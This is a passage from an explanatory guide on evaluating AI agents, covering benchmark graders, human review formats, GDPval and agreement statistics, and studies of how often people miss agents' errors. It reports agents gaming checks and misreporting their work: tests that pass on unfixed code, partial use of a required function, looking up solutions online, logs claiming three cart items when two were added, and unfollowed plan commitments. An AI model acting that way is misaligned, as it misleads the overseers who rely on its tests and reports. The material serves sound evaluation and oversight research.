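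Several of the resulting checks address familiar faults. The grader limits which files an agent may change and how many lines it may add, which catches needless edits. If a test would fail only because the agent chose a different function name, a language model adapts the test to the agent's code. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, found that only one fix in nine included a performance test, and that for most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the code without the fix. Such tests provide no evidence that the fix worked. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses a related check, in which the agent's tests must fail after the researchers disable the code the tests are supposed to cover.

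One FrontierCode task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is correct, so the patch would pass a test that checks only the output. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch. Once the maintainer writes down that every line must go through the function, a grader can apply that requirement to every patch.

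Cognition's own analysis found that FrontierCode passes bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but the maintainer still had to recognize the `LOG_WARNING` problem before anyone could write a rule about it. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point against the objection that benchmarks only need better design. Even careful designers, they argue, cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, so somebody has to keep reading transcripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the newer version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, a rule that the June announcement did not mention.

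Time is another limit. At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many companies use to compare models, but it makes no sense to spend 40 hours on a single request that a developer could review in half an hour.

People can also disagree about how much a written rule should matter. Another maintainer might have accepted the `LOG_WARNING` patch and fixed the remaining lines later. *SWE Atlas* has a model judge assess where an agent puts its tests and whether they follow the project's conventions, but leaves these assessments out of the final score. The judge's only mandatory written criteria for the tests concern whether they cover everything they should.

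A test is not independent of the code if the agent writes both. *Position* argues that the user then has to check whether the tests match what they intended, as well as check the code. An agent that treats every currency as having two decimal places will probably write a test that requires "500.00" for a price in yen.

A person can judge some work for which nobody can yet describe a good result in enough detail to write an automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers judged the designs and considered none of them useful. A program could have checked that each design was complete and in the right format, but deciding whether any was worth using required people who knew what they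 wanted to find out. The article also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

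## How are human judgements of agent work collected and compared?

A reviewer's verdict on an agent's work depends on the work, the question they answer, what they see and what they know. A team using these verdicts has to choose a format and a group of reviewers, then estimate how much of the difference between verdicts comes from the agent and how much from the reviewers.

### Accept or reject

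In the simplest format, a reviewer decides whether a result is good enough to use. For the refund agent, the reviewer looks at the reply and the database entry, then accepts or rejects the run. A supervisor makes the same kind of decision at work. The team can calculate pass@1 and pass^k from these verdicts as it would from test results.

Accept-or-reject judgements treat all rejected work as equally bad. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. That agent has done meaningfully better than one that fails immediately, but a reviewer would reject both. The verdict also depends on how strict each reviewer is. Two reviewers may agree that a report is slightly too long, but only one might reject it for that.

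### Scoring against a list of criteria

With a written list, the reviewer judges each part of the agent's work separately. For the water bottle, the reviewer might check whether the agent found the right order, refunded the right amount, used the original card and explained the decision. When two reviewers disagree, the list shows which point they disagree about.

Judges' marks on individual criteria can be combined into a score in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with 44 to 90 criteria per task and a median of 55. The company reports both the share of criteria that an agent meets and how often its work meets all of them. These two figures can differ widely. An agent with a 98% chance of meeting each of 55 independent criteria would meet them all on only 33% of tasks. Language models judge the work in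 this test, but the same calculation would apply if lawyers did.

A list of criteria also covers only what its writers thought of. When Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, asked experts to choose freely between pairs of thorough answers, invented claims were a main reason for their choices. The criteria had not covered such claims well enough, so the current version of the test checks every document for them and gives a score of zero to any task with a serious one.

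### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, a reviewer sees two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and says which is better. The reviewer doesn't need a pass mark or a complete list of criteria. OpenAI used this format for GDPval, a benchmark of office work introduced in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). OpenAI published 220 of these tasks and used them for its main results.

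Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation judged each attempt. Each expert received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of which came from a human professional. The expert ranked the pieces and wrote a justification. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the experts used detailed lists of criteria as they compared, so the design combined ranking with criteria-based assessment.

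Each task had nine comparisons, for a total of 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so judging one model took about a year of full-time work for one person. Experts judging a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch.

Time spent judging also reduces the time a model saves at work. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues added the time to review each result, and to redo the work whenever the reviewer did not prefer the model's version, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as having the professional do everything.

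Hiding the source only partly worked. The researchers removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left the style alone because changing it would have changed the work the experts were judging. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have acted on these clues, and METR's maintainers may have recognized AI-written code in the same way. A team can ask reviewers, after each verdict, to guess which piece came from the agent. If those who guess correctly favour one side more than those who guess wrongly, knowledge of the source may have affected the verdicts.

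Reviewers may also reward polished work over correct work. On questions with known answers, *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings of models from paired comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This supports the rankings more than the individual comparisons, whose mistakes can cancel out when many are combined. It is weaker evidence for work with no known answer, where teams most need human judgement.

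### What a win or loss leaves out

Comparing two pieces of work does not show whether either is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts to rate how bad its work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In about half, the expert found the work usable but weaker than the human's. In the remaining 23%, the expert preferred GPT-5's version.

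Reviewers who compare two agents may prefer one agent's work without judging it good enough. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Academic Survey* that experts preferred their agent's literature surveys to those of a simpler system on 27 of 30 topics. This is good evidence that the agent improved on that system, but all 30 surveys might still have fallen below a journal's standard for publication.

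Scores also depend on how the scorer counts ties. If an agent wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, its score is 40% when only wins count, 60% when ties count as wins, and 50% when each tie counts as half a win. Epoch AI shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

The best-known GDPval scores count ties as successes. In the original study, the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. A later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives roughly 74% for the best model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

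Newer models do appear in GDPval-AA, a version that Artificial Analysis runs on the same 220 tasks with its own harness. It differs from the original in two important ways. Language models do the judging, and they compare one model's work with another's rather than with a professional's. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

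P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In late November 2026, the three highest ratings on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page were 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1857 for Muse Wonder Full and 1856 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so no model was clearly ahead. The scale is set by arbitrarily giving one DeepSeek model a rating of 1600, so a rating shows how a model compares with other models, but not how often a professional would prefer its work to a colleague's.

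Each model attempts each GDPval-AA task only once, so the ratings also can't show how much its work varies from run to run.

### Outcome or route

GDPval's experts judged the deliverable without seeing how the model had made it. This works for deciding which version a client would prefer, but the experts can miss that a correct figure was a guess, which the model might get wrong on the next run. Reviewers who see the model's steps can therefore spot risks to future runs that they would miss by looking only at a good result.

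Reading transcripts freely is a good way to discover unfamiliar problems. However, Anthropic warns that coverage is uneven, that tiredness and differences between reviewers affect the results, and that the method usually produces impressions rather than numbers. A structured reading reduces these problems by giving every reviewer the same questions. For the refund agent, they might be:

- Did the agent read the policy before it decided?
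- Did the customer confirm the return before the agent recorded it?
- At which step did the first error occur?
- Did the agent's closing message match the database?

The team can count the answers. Suppose the agent skipped the policy in 7 of 20 runs but still paid the right refund in 5 of those 7. An outcome check would find only two failures, while someone reading the transcripts would also find the five runs in which the agent paid the right refund by luck.

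Reviewers who judge both an agent's result and the steps it took should record their judgement of the result first. Otherwise, the agent's confident explanation can make a poor result look reasonable, or clumsy steps can make a good result look worse than it is.

Written reasons can also be counted. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' justifications and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A team could use these findings to decide what to fix, which it could not do from a win rate alone.

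### Choosing the reviewers

Experts cost the most, but only they can spot some errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, specialists with doctorates answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside the field managed only 34% with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis. The gap may be smaller when the two groups review answers, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Still, someone who can't find the right answer with web access is unlikely to judge one reliably.

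Users know what they wanted, while an outside expert has to infer it. A patient can say whether an agent's letter answered their question, but usually not whether the dose in it is safe. Companies can also learn from users without asking for their judgements, by giving two versions of an agent to different groups and comparing how many people finish their task. Anthropic notes that these experiments measure real results but take days or weeks and reveal little about why one version did better.

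Paid raters without specialist knowledge are easier to find in large numbers than experts. They can check visible facts, such as whether a report has the requested sections, and judge whether an explanation is clear to an ordinary reader. Experts can write criteria that let other graders judge work they otherwise could not. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model applies them.

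### Cohen's kappa

When two reviewers judge the same work, the simplest measure of reviewer agreement is the share of results on which they give the same verdict. Suppose two people each judge the same 100 refund runs:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First reviewer rejects | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

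They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 runs, or 75%. But both accept most of what they see, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer accepted the same number of runs at random. The first reviewer accepts 70% and the second 75%, so by chance both would accept 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the runs and both would reject 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. That makes p_e 60%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. The reviewers achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

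For a quarter of the customers, the decision depends on which reviewer reads the case. The two reviewers' acceptance rates differ by only five points, so a manager who saw just the totals might miss this.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose the agent improves, and the reviewers now both accept 90 runs, both reject 2, and each reject 4 that the other accepts. Agreement rises to 92%, but chance agreement rises to about 89%, and kappa falls to 0.29. The low value is still a reason for concern, because the reviewers agreed on only two of the ten runs that at least one of them rejected, but it does not mean that they have become less careful. A team should publish the full table of verdicts alongside kappa so that readers can see whether it fell because reviewers disagreed more often or because rejections became rarer.

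The correction also calculates p_e as if reviewers accepted work at random. They seldom do, so p_e is a baseline for comparison rather than an estimate of how often they guessed.

### What GDPval's 71% means

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and with an automatic grader, built on GPT-5, 66% of the time. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it favoured the human's. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 1 if they match, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if one favours the model and the other favours the human. The 71% is an average of these agreement scores, not the share of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict.

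The figure is not corrected for chance agreement. The researchers say that kappa and similar statistics are "less directly applicable" because their scores are ordered, with a tie between the two preferences. But weighted kappa can handle ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses, so the ordering does not rule out a correction.

The unrounded agreement figures are 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and the automatic grader. How much of this is chance depends on how often experts chose each option. Chance agreement would be 50% if they picked a side by tossing a coin and never called a tie, and 56% if they chose equally among the three options. Under these assumptions, the experts' weighted kappa is about 0.42 or 0.34, respectively. The automatic grader achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, which is less impressive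 than the paper's description of "within 5%" of human agreement.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers suggest that these models' work was easier to tell from a professional's, but chance may also explain part of the result. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two experts who each chose it at random 12.5% of the time, and the human otherwise, would agree on 78% of cases.

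### When disagreement is an error

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed a fact. If a refund went to the wrong card and one reviewer didn't notice, showing that person the database entry settles the disagreement. Reviewers can also disagree when both know all the relevant facts. One may want a short explanation and the other a complete one, or one may value goodwill towards a late customer more than applying the policy strictly.

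A team can investigate why two reviewers disagree by collecting their verdicts independently, then having each read the other's reasons and judge again. It should calculate agreement from the first verdicts, because the second ones are no longer independent. If a reviewer changes their verdict after seeing a fact they missed, that suggests the first verdict was an error. If both keep their verdicts and can explain the difference, they probably want different things. The team can also give a reviewer the same work again a few weeks later. A reviewer who then contradicts their earlier verdict is being inconsistent rather than expressing a settled preference.

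GDPval probably contains both kinds. Experts rated 89% of the published tasks as well specified, so vague instructions are unlikely to account for most of the disagreement. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Reviewers could reasonably choose different winners depending on whether they care most about presentation or the calculations.

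More reviewers and a majority vote can correct careless errors, unless most reviewers make the same one. A vote is a poor way to settle differences in what people want. If two of three accountants prefer a short memo, the majority verdict doesn't help the third accountant's clients. The team can report each group's verdicts separately or split the question. Artificial Analysis splits the question in another test of office work, where judges compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately. When a company needs a single rule, as with late refunds, whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide, and reviewers can then apply that decision.

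Anthropic defines a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and advises teams to refine any task that fails this standard. This makes scores more consistent, and it is sound advice when the task's instructions are flawed. But applying it to every task would remove those on which competent people want different things. Anthropic itself notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards.

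### Tasks, runs and reviewers together

An agent's average score from human review varies for three reasons. The tasks are a sample, the agent's work differs between runs, and reviewers differ over the same run. If T is the number of tasks, K the number of runs per task and R the number of reviewers per run, then:

variance of the mean = V_task / T + V_run / (TK) + V_reviewer / (TKR)

As in the intraclass correlation, V_task is the variance between tasks and V_run is the variance between runs of one task. V_reviewer measures how much reviewers' verdicts on one run differ. The formula assumes that the tasks, the runs and the reviewers' errors are independent. Extra reviewers reduce only the last term, extra runs reduce the last two, and extra tasks reduce all three.

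In an illustrative case, an acceptance is scored as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the variance is 0.10 between tasks, 0.08 between runs of the same task and 0.06 between reviewers of the same run. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a single verdict when reviewers accept 60% of the work (0.6 × 0.4). If a team collects 200 judgements by having one reviewer judge one run of each of 200 tasks, the variance of the mean is 0.24 / 200 = 0.0012, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.035. If the team instead uses 50 tasks, with two runs of each and two reviewers per run, the variance is 0.10 / 50 + 0.08 / 100 + 0.06 / 200 = 0.0031, and the standard error is about 0.056.

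| Tasks | Runs per task | Reviewers per run | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 0.056 |
| 220 | 1 | 1 | 220 | 0.033 |
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 1,980 | 0.025 |

The last row uses the same design as GDPval, but its variances do not come from GDPval. Nine times as many judgements on the same 220 tasks reduce the standard error by only about a quarter. Adding more runs and reviewers could not bring it below 0.021, because the choice of tasks alone contributes that much.

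As with automatic tests, a team that wants only the average should judge as many tasks as possible once each. But a single verdict per task cannot show why the verdicts differ. An agent that does the same task well one day and badly the next can produce the same 200 verdicts as a steady agent whose reviewers disagree. The design with 50 tasks separates the two, because the team can compare pairs of verdicts:

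| Pair of verdicts by different reviewers | Chance that they disagree | Half of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same run | 12% | 0.06 = V_reviewer |
| On two runs of the same task | 28% | 0.14 = V_reviewer + V_run |
| On runs of different tasks | 48% | 0.24 = all three |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives V_run = 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. In this example, the agent's instability contributes more than the reviewers' disagreement, so the team should work on the agent first. If the reviewers' disagreement contributed more, clearer criteria would probably help more.

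These estimates are rough because the design has only 100 runs with two verdicts each, and at a 12% disagreement rate the team would expect about 12 disagreements. A compromise is to have one reviewer judge one run on each of 80 tasks, and two reviewers judge each of two runs on another 30 tasks chosen at random. This also takes 200 judgements and gives a standard error of about 0.044, but only 60 runs can be used to compare reviewers.

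### A reviewer's constant bias

The formula treats each reviewer's departures from the typical verdict as random errors that average out. A consistently lenient reviewer does not fit this assumption. If such a reviewer judges every run and has an acceptance rate 10 percentage points above a typical reviewer's, the measured rate will be 10 points too high. Adding tasks and runs does not reduce this bias, and the standard error does not include it.

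If several reviewers share the work equally, their differences in leniency add another term, V_leniency / J, where J is the number of reviewers in the whole study. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so its variance is 0.0025. With two reviewers sharing the 200 single judgements, the extra term is 0.00125, about as large as the other three together, and the standard error rises from 0.035 to about 0.05. With ten reviewers, it would be about 0.038. Two people making 100 judgements each therefore provide much less information than 200 judgements would if reviewers were equally lenient.

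Constant leniency matters less when a team compares two agents. If each reviewer judges the same share of both agents' work, the leniency raises both average scores equally and cancels out of the difference. But if a lenient reviewer judges one agent and a strict reviewer judges the other, the difference between the reviewers will look like a difference between the agents. In a blind comparison of two pieces of work, a reviewer's general strictness has little effect because it applies to both, but a constant preference for polished documents still favours whichever agent produces them.

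A bias that all the reviewers share is harder to detect. If every reviewer trusts the agent's closing message and none opens the database, they will all agree that refunds were issued when they were not. Kappa could be 1, and V_reviewer would be 0. To find such a bias, the team has to include some runs whose correct verdict it already knows.

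## How often do people miss an agent's mistakes?

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by giving them work that contains known errors. In three experiments published in 2026, people missed between 46% and 86% of these errors. The rates are not directly comparable because the work differed and some errors were harder to find than others.

### Hidden faults in working code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its solution straight into the file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied checks caught in two others, and had a fault that the checks missed in the last two. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered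 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on the faults they fixed and 5.8 on the others, although fixing a fault also takes time.

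In one task, the agent had to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards a test of this kind:

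| What happened in the 43 failures | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the fault, but they didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

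Most participants therefore did some checking of their own. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested for a problem specific to the task.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

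Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized more of the faults. The feedback may have helped, but participants also had more practice by then.

### Wrong answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows the user a long list of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

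In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

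Participants in that study could change the agent's plan and try again, so its results do not isolate their skill as reviewers. The third study isolated this skill by having twelve new participants judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used either a copy of the usual display or a new one that listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, contradicted or unknown. The new display also listed the agent's assumptions and linked both lists to the relevant steps and screenshots.

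Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the usual display and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of judgement imply that both extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, and its estimate of the rise in confidence is imprecise.

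### Approving commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Approving these requests is a separate job from reviewing code because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an action may never appear in the code. A developer could read every line of a finished program and not learn that the agent had deleted a folder while writing it.

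Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in its coding agent. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

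Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual and may have been less careful. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for example by approving requests faster from the start. The low overall rate does not depend on the timing, but the decline over a session might.

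Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had not given the user enough information to decide (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

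*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that the developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task. Even a clear description of the command is not enough, because deleting a folder may be right in one task and disastrous in another.

### Pull requests over several months

Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review agents' plans, cites evidence that reviewers approve more of agents' code as they gain experience with it. That evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

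The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation, or responding less to something after meeting it many times, best fits this pattern. They emphasize that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would have the same effect, because reviewers have less to say about changes that need no correction. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but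 not that they missed more errors. Moreover, 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

### Why people miss errors

An agent's mistakes often look like good work. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000, with the help of a language model. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and invented academic references, which can look just like real ones until somebody looks them up. An academic outside the firm discovered these errors after publication.

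People also check the parts that are easiest to see. Participants in the browser studies often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error in another step. Many programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues confirmed that the example worked, but the fault affected other inputs.

Thorough checking takes a lot of work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they found its code harder to review than their own because they had not written it. They had therefore adopted four shortcuts:

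- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Trusting the agent this way is risky because a reviewer who is new to the language has little chance of recognizing a mistake. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and skimming a throwaway prototype may well be sensible. The interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

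Reviewers may also change their idea of a good result after they have seen one. A participant in the first browser study asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". Five may have been enough for what the participant needed, or the participant may have lowered the standard to fit the result. Other participants added requirements after seeing what the agent had found. Reviewers who write down their requirements before looking at the result can at least see when those requirements have changed.

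Habituation affects whether people check an agent's work at all. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues had learned from repeated confirmation prompts to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

People working with agents can catch errors that the agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of agents and a person. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents caught some errors first, and nobody could count the errors that everyone missed, so these percentages don't measure only the person's skill. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

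### How variation makes this worse

People can reasonably check an agent less after a series of good results if the next result will be like the last ones, but they can be much less sure of this when the agent's results vary. Suppose the refund agent handles 20 requests correctly in a row. An agent that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the series does not rule out a failure rate that high.

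The programming experiment suggests that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. The second group had only six people, so the finding is tentative. But if an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, nine out of ten failures will come immediately after a success, when reviewers may be paying least attention.

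A more reliable agent may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 refunds and the supervisor catches six, so four get through. The company then improves the agent so that it makes only five mistakes, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches only one, so four still get through.

Variation also makes corrections more work to check. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts. One developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when their answers were similar. This comparison helps catch errors that only one agent makes, but it can miss a mistake that both make.

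### Whether better displays help

Reviewers may miss some errors because of what the display leaves out. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that reviewers can look ineffective because the software has hidden the evidence they need, such as when a request shows a command but not its effects. Felder et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. tried to improve review by showing the agent's assumptions.

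In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three new displays. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The third study balanced the tasks across displays, and an improved version of the list did not help participants catch more wrong answers.

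Despite that result, listing an agent's assumptions may still help users. Each task in the third study had a single correct answer, and several participants said that assumptions would be more useful in everyday work. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only the user knows whether that is right, yet just two participants noticed the assumption in the ordinary display. A list of assumptions seems most promising for choices like this one, where the request left out a detail the agent needed. It is less likely to expose a mistake that the agent has not recognized as an assumption.

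Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one software feature with an agent's ordinary planning mode and another with Waypoint, which separates assumptions supported by the existing code from those the agent has only asserted, and lists criteria for when the work is complete. With Waypoint, developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 in the ordinary mode, including the agent's revision time.

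The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plans, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. The researchers did not plant errors in the plans, so we can't tell from this study whether Waypoint helped developers catch more errors. As in the third browser study, the new display made people more confident without a measured improvement in their judgement or understanding.

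Evidence shown with a result can help or mislead people, depending on where the evidence comes from. Participants in the second browser study sometimes accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting evidence. In the third study, the new display put a green check mark beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent was wrong. The researchers suspect these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

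An independent test result is more useful. In the programming experiment, participants recognized the fault in 30 of the 35 cases where their own tests exposed it. They therefore had more trouble getting the right evidence than interpreting it, which suggests that a display should include tests for the most likely problems. But those participants had mostly chosen the tests themselves and knew what they were looking for. Someone who receives the same results in a long report might overlook them.

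Another approach is to ask people to make fewer but more important decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they consider plans more carefully, but they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one. If people do detect fewer mistakes as a session goes on, that is another reason to ask them less often. None of these studies directly compared many small approvals with a few large ones.

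People don't always review an agent's plan carefully. Of the ten people Felder and colleagues interviewed before designing Waypoint, six described skimming or rushing their plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. The result still needs checking after someone approves a plan, because the agent may not follow it. When agents carried out the plans from the Waypoint study, they failed to follow 9 of the 51 commitments that developers had added and the researchers could assess.

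For the refund agent, this evidence favours asking the supervisor to approve the payment once instead of approving every database search that leads to it. The screen should show the price paid, the proposed refund, the card and the delivery date, taken from the shop's records rather than the agent's summary. It should also show any assumption that affects the decision, such as whether the return period began on the day of purchase or the day of delivery. The shop can test the screen by adding refunds it knows are wrong, with payments disabled, and counting how many the supervisor approves.

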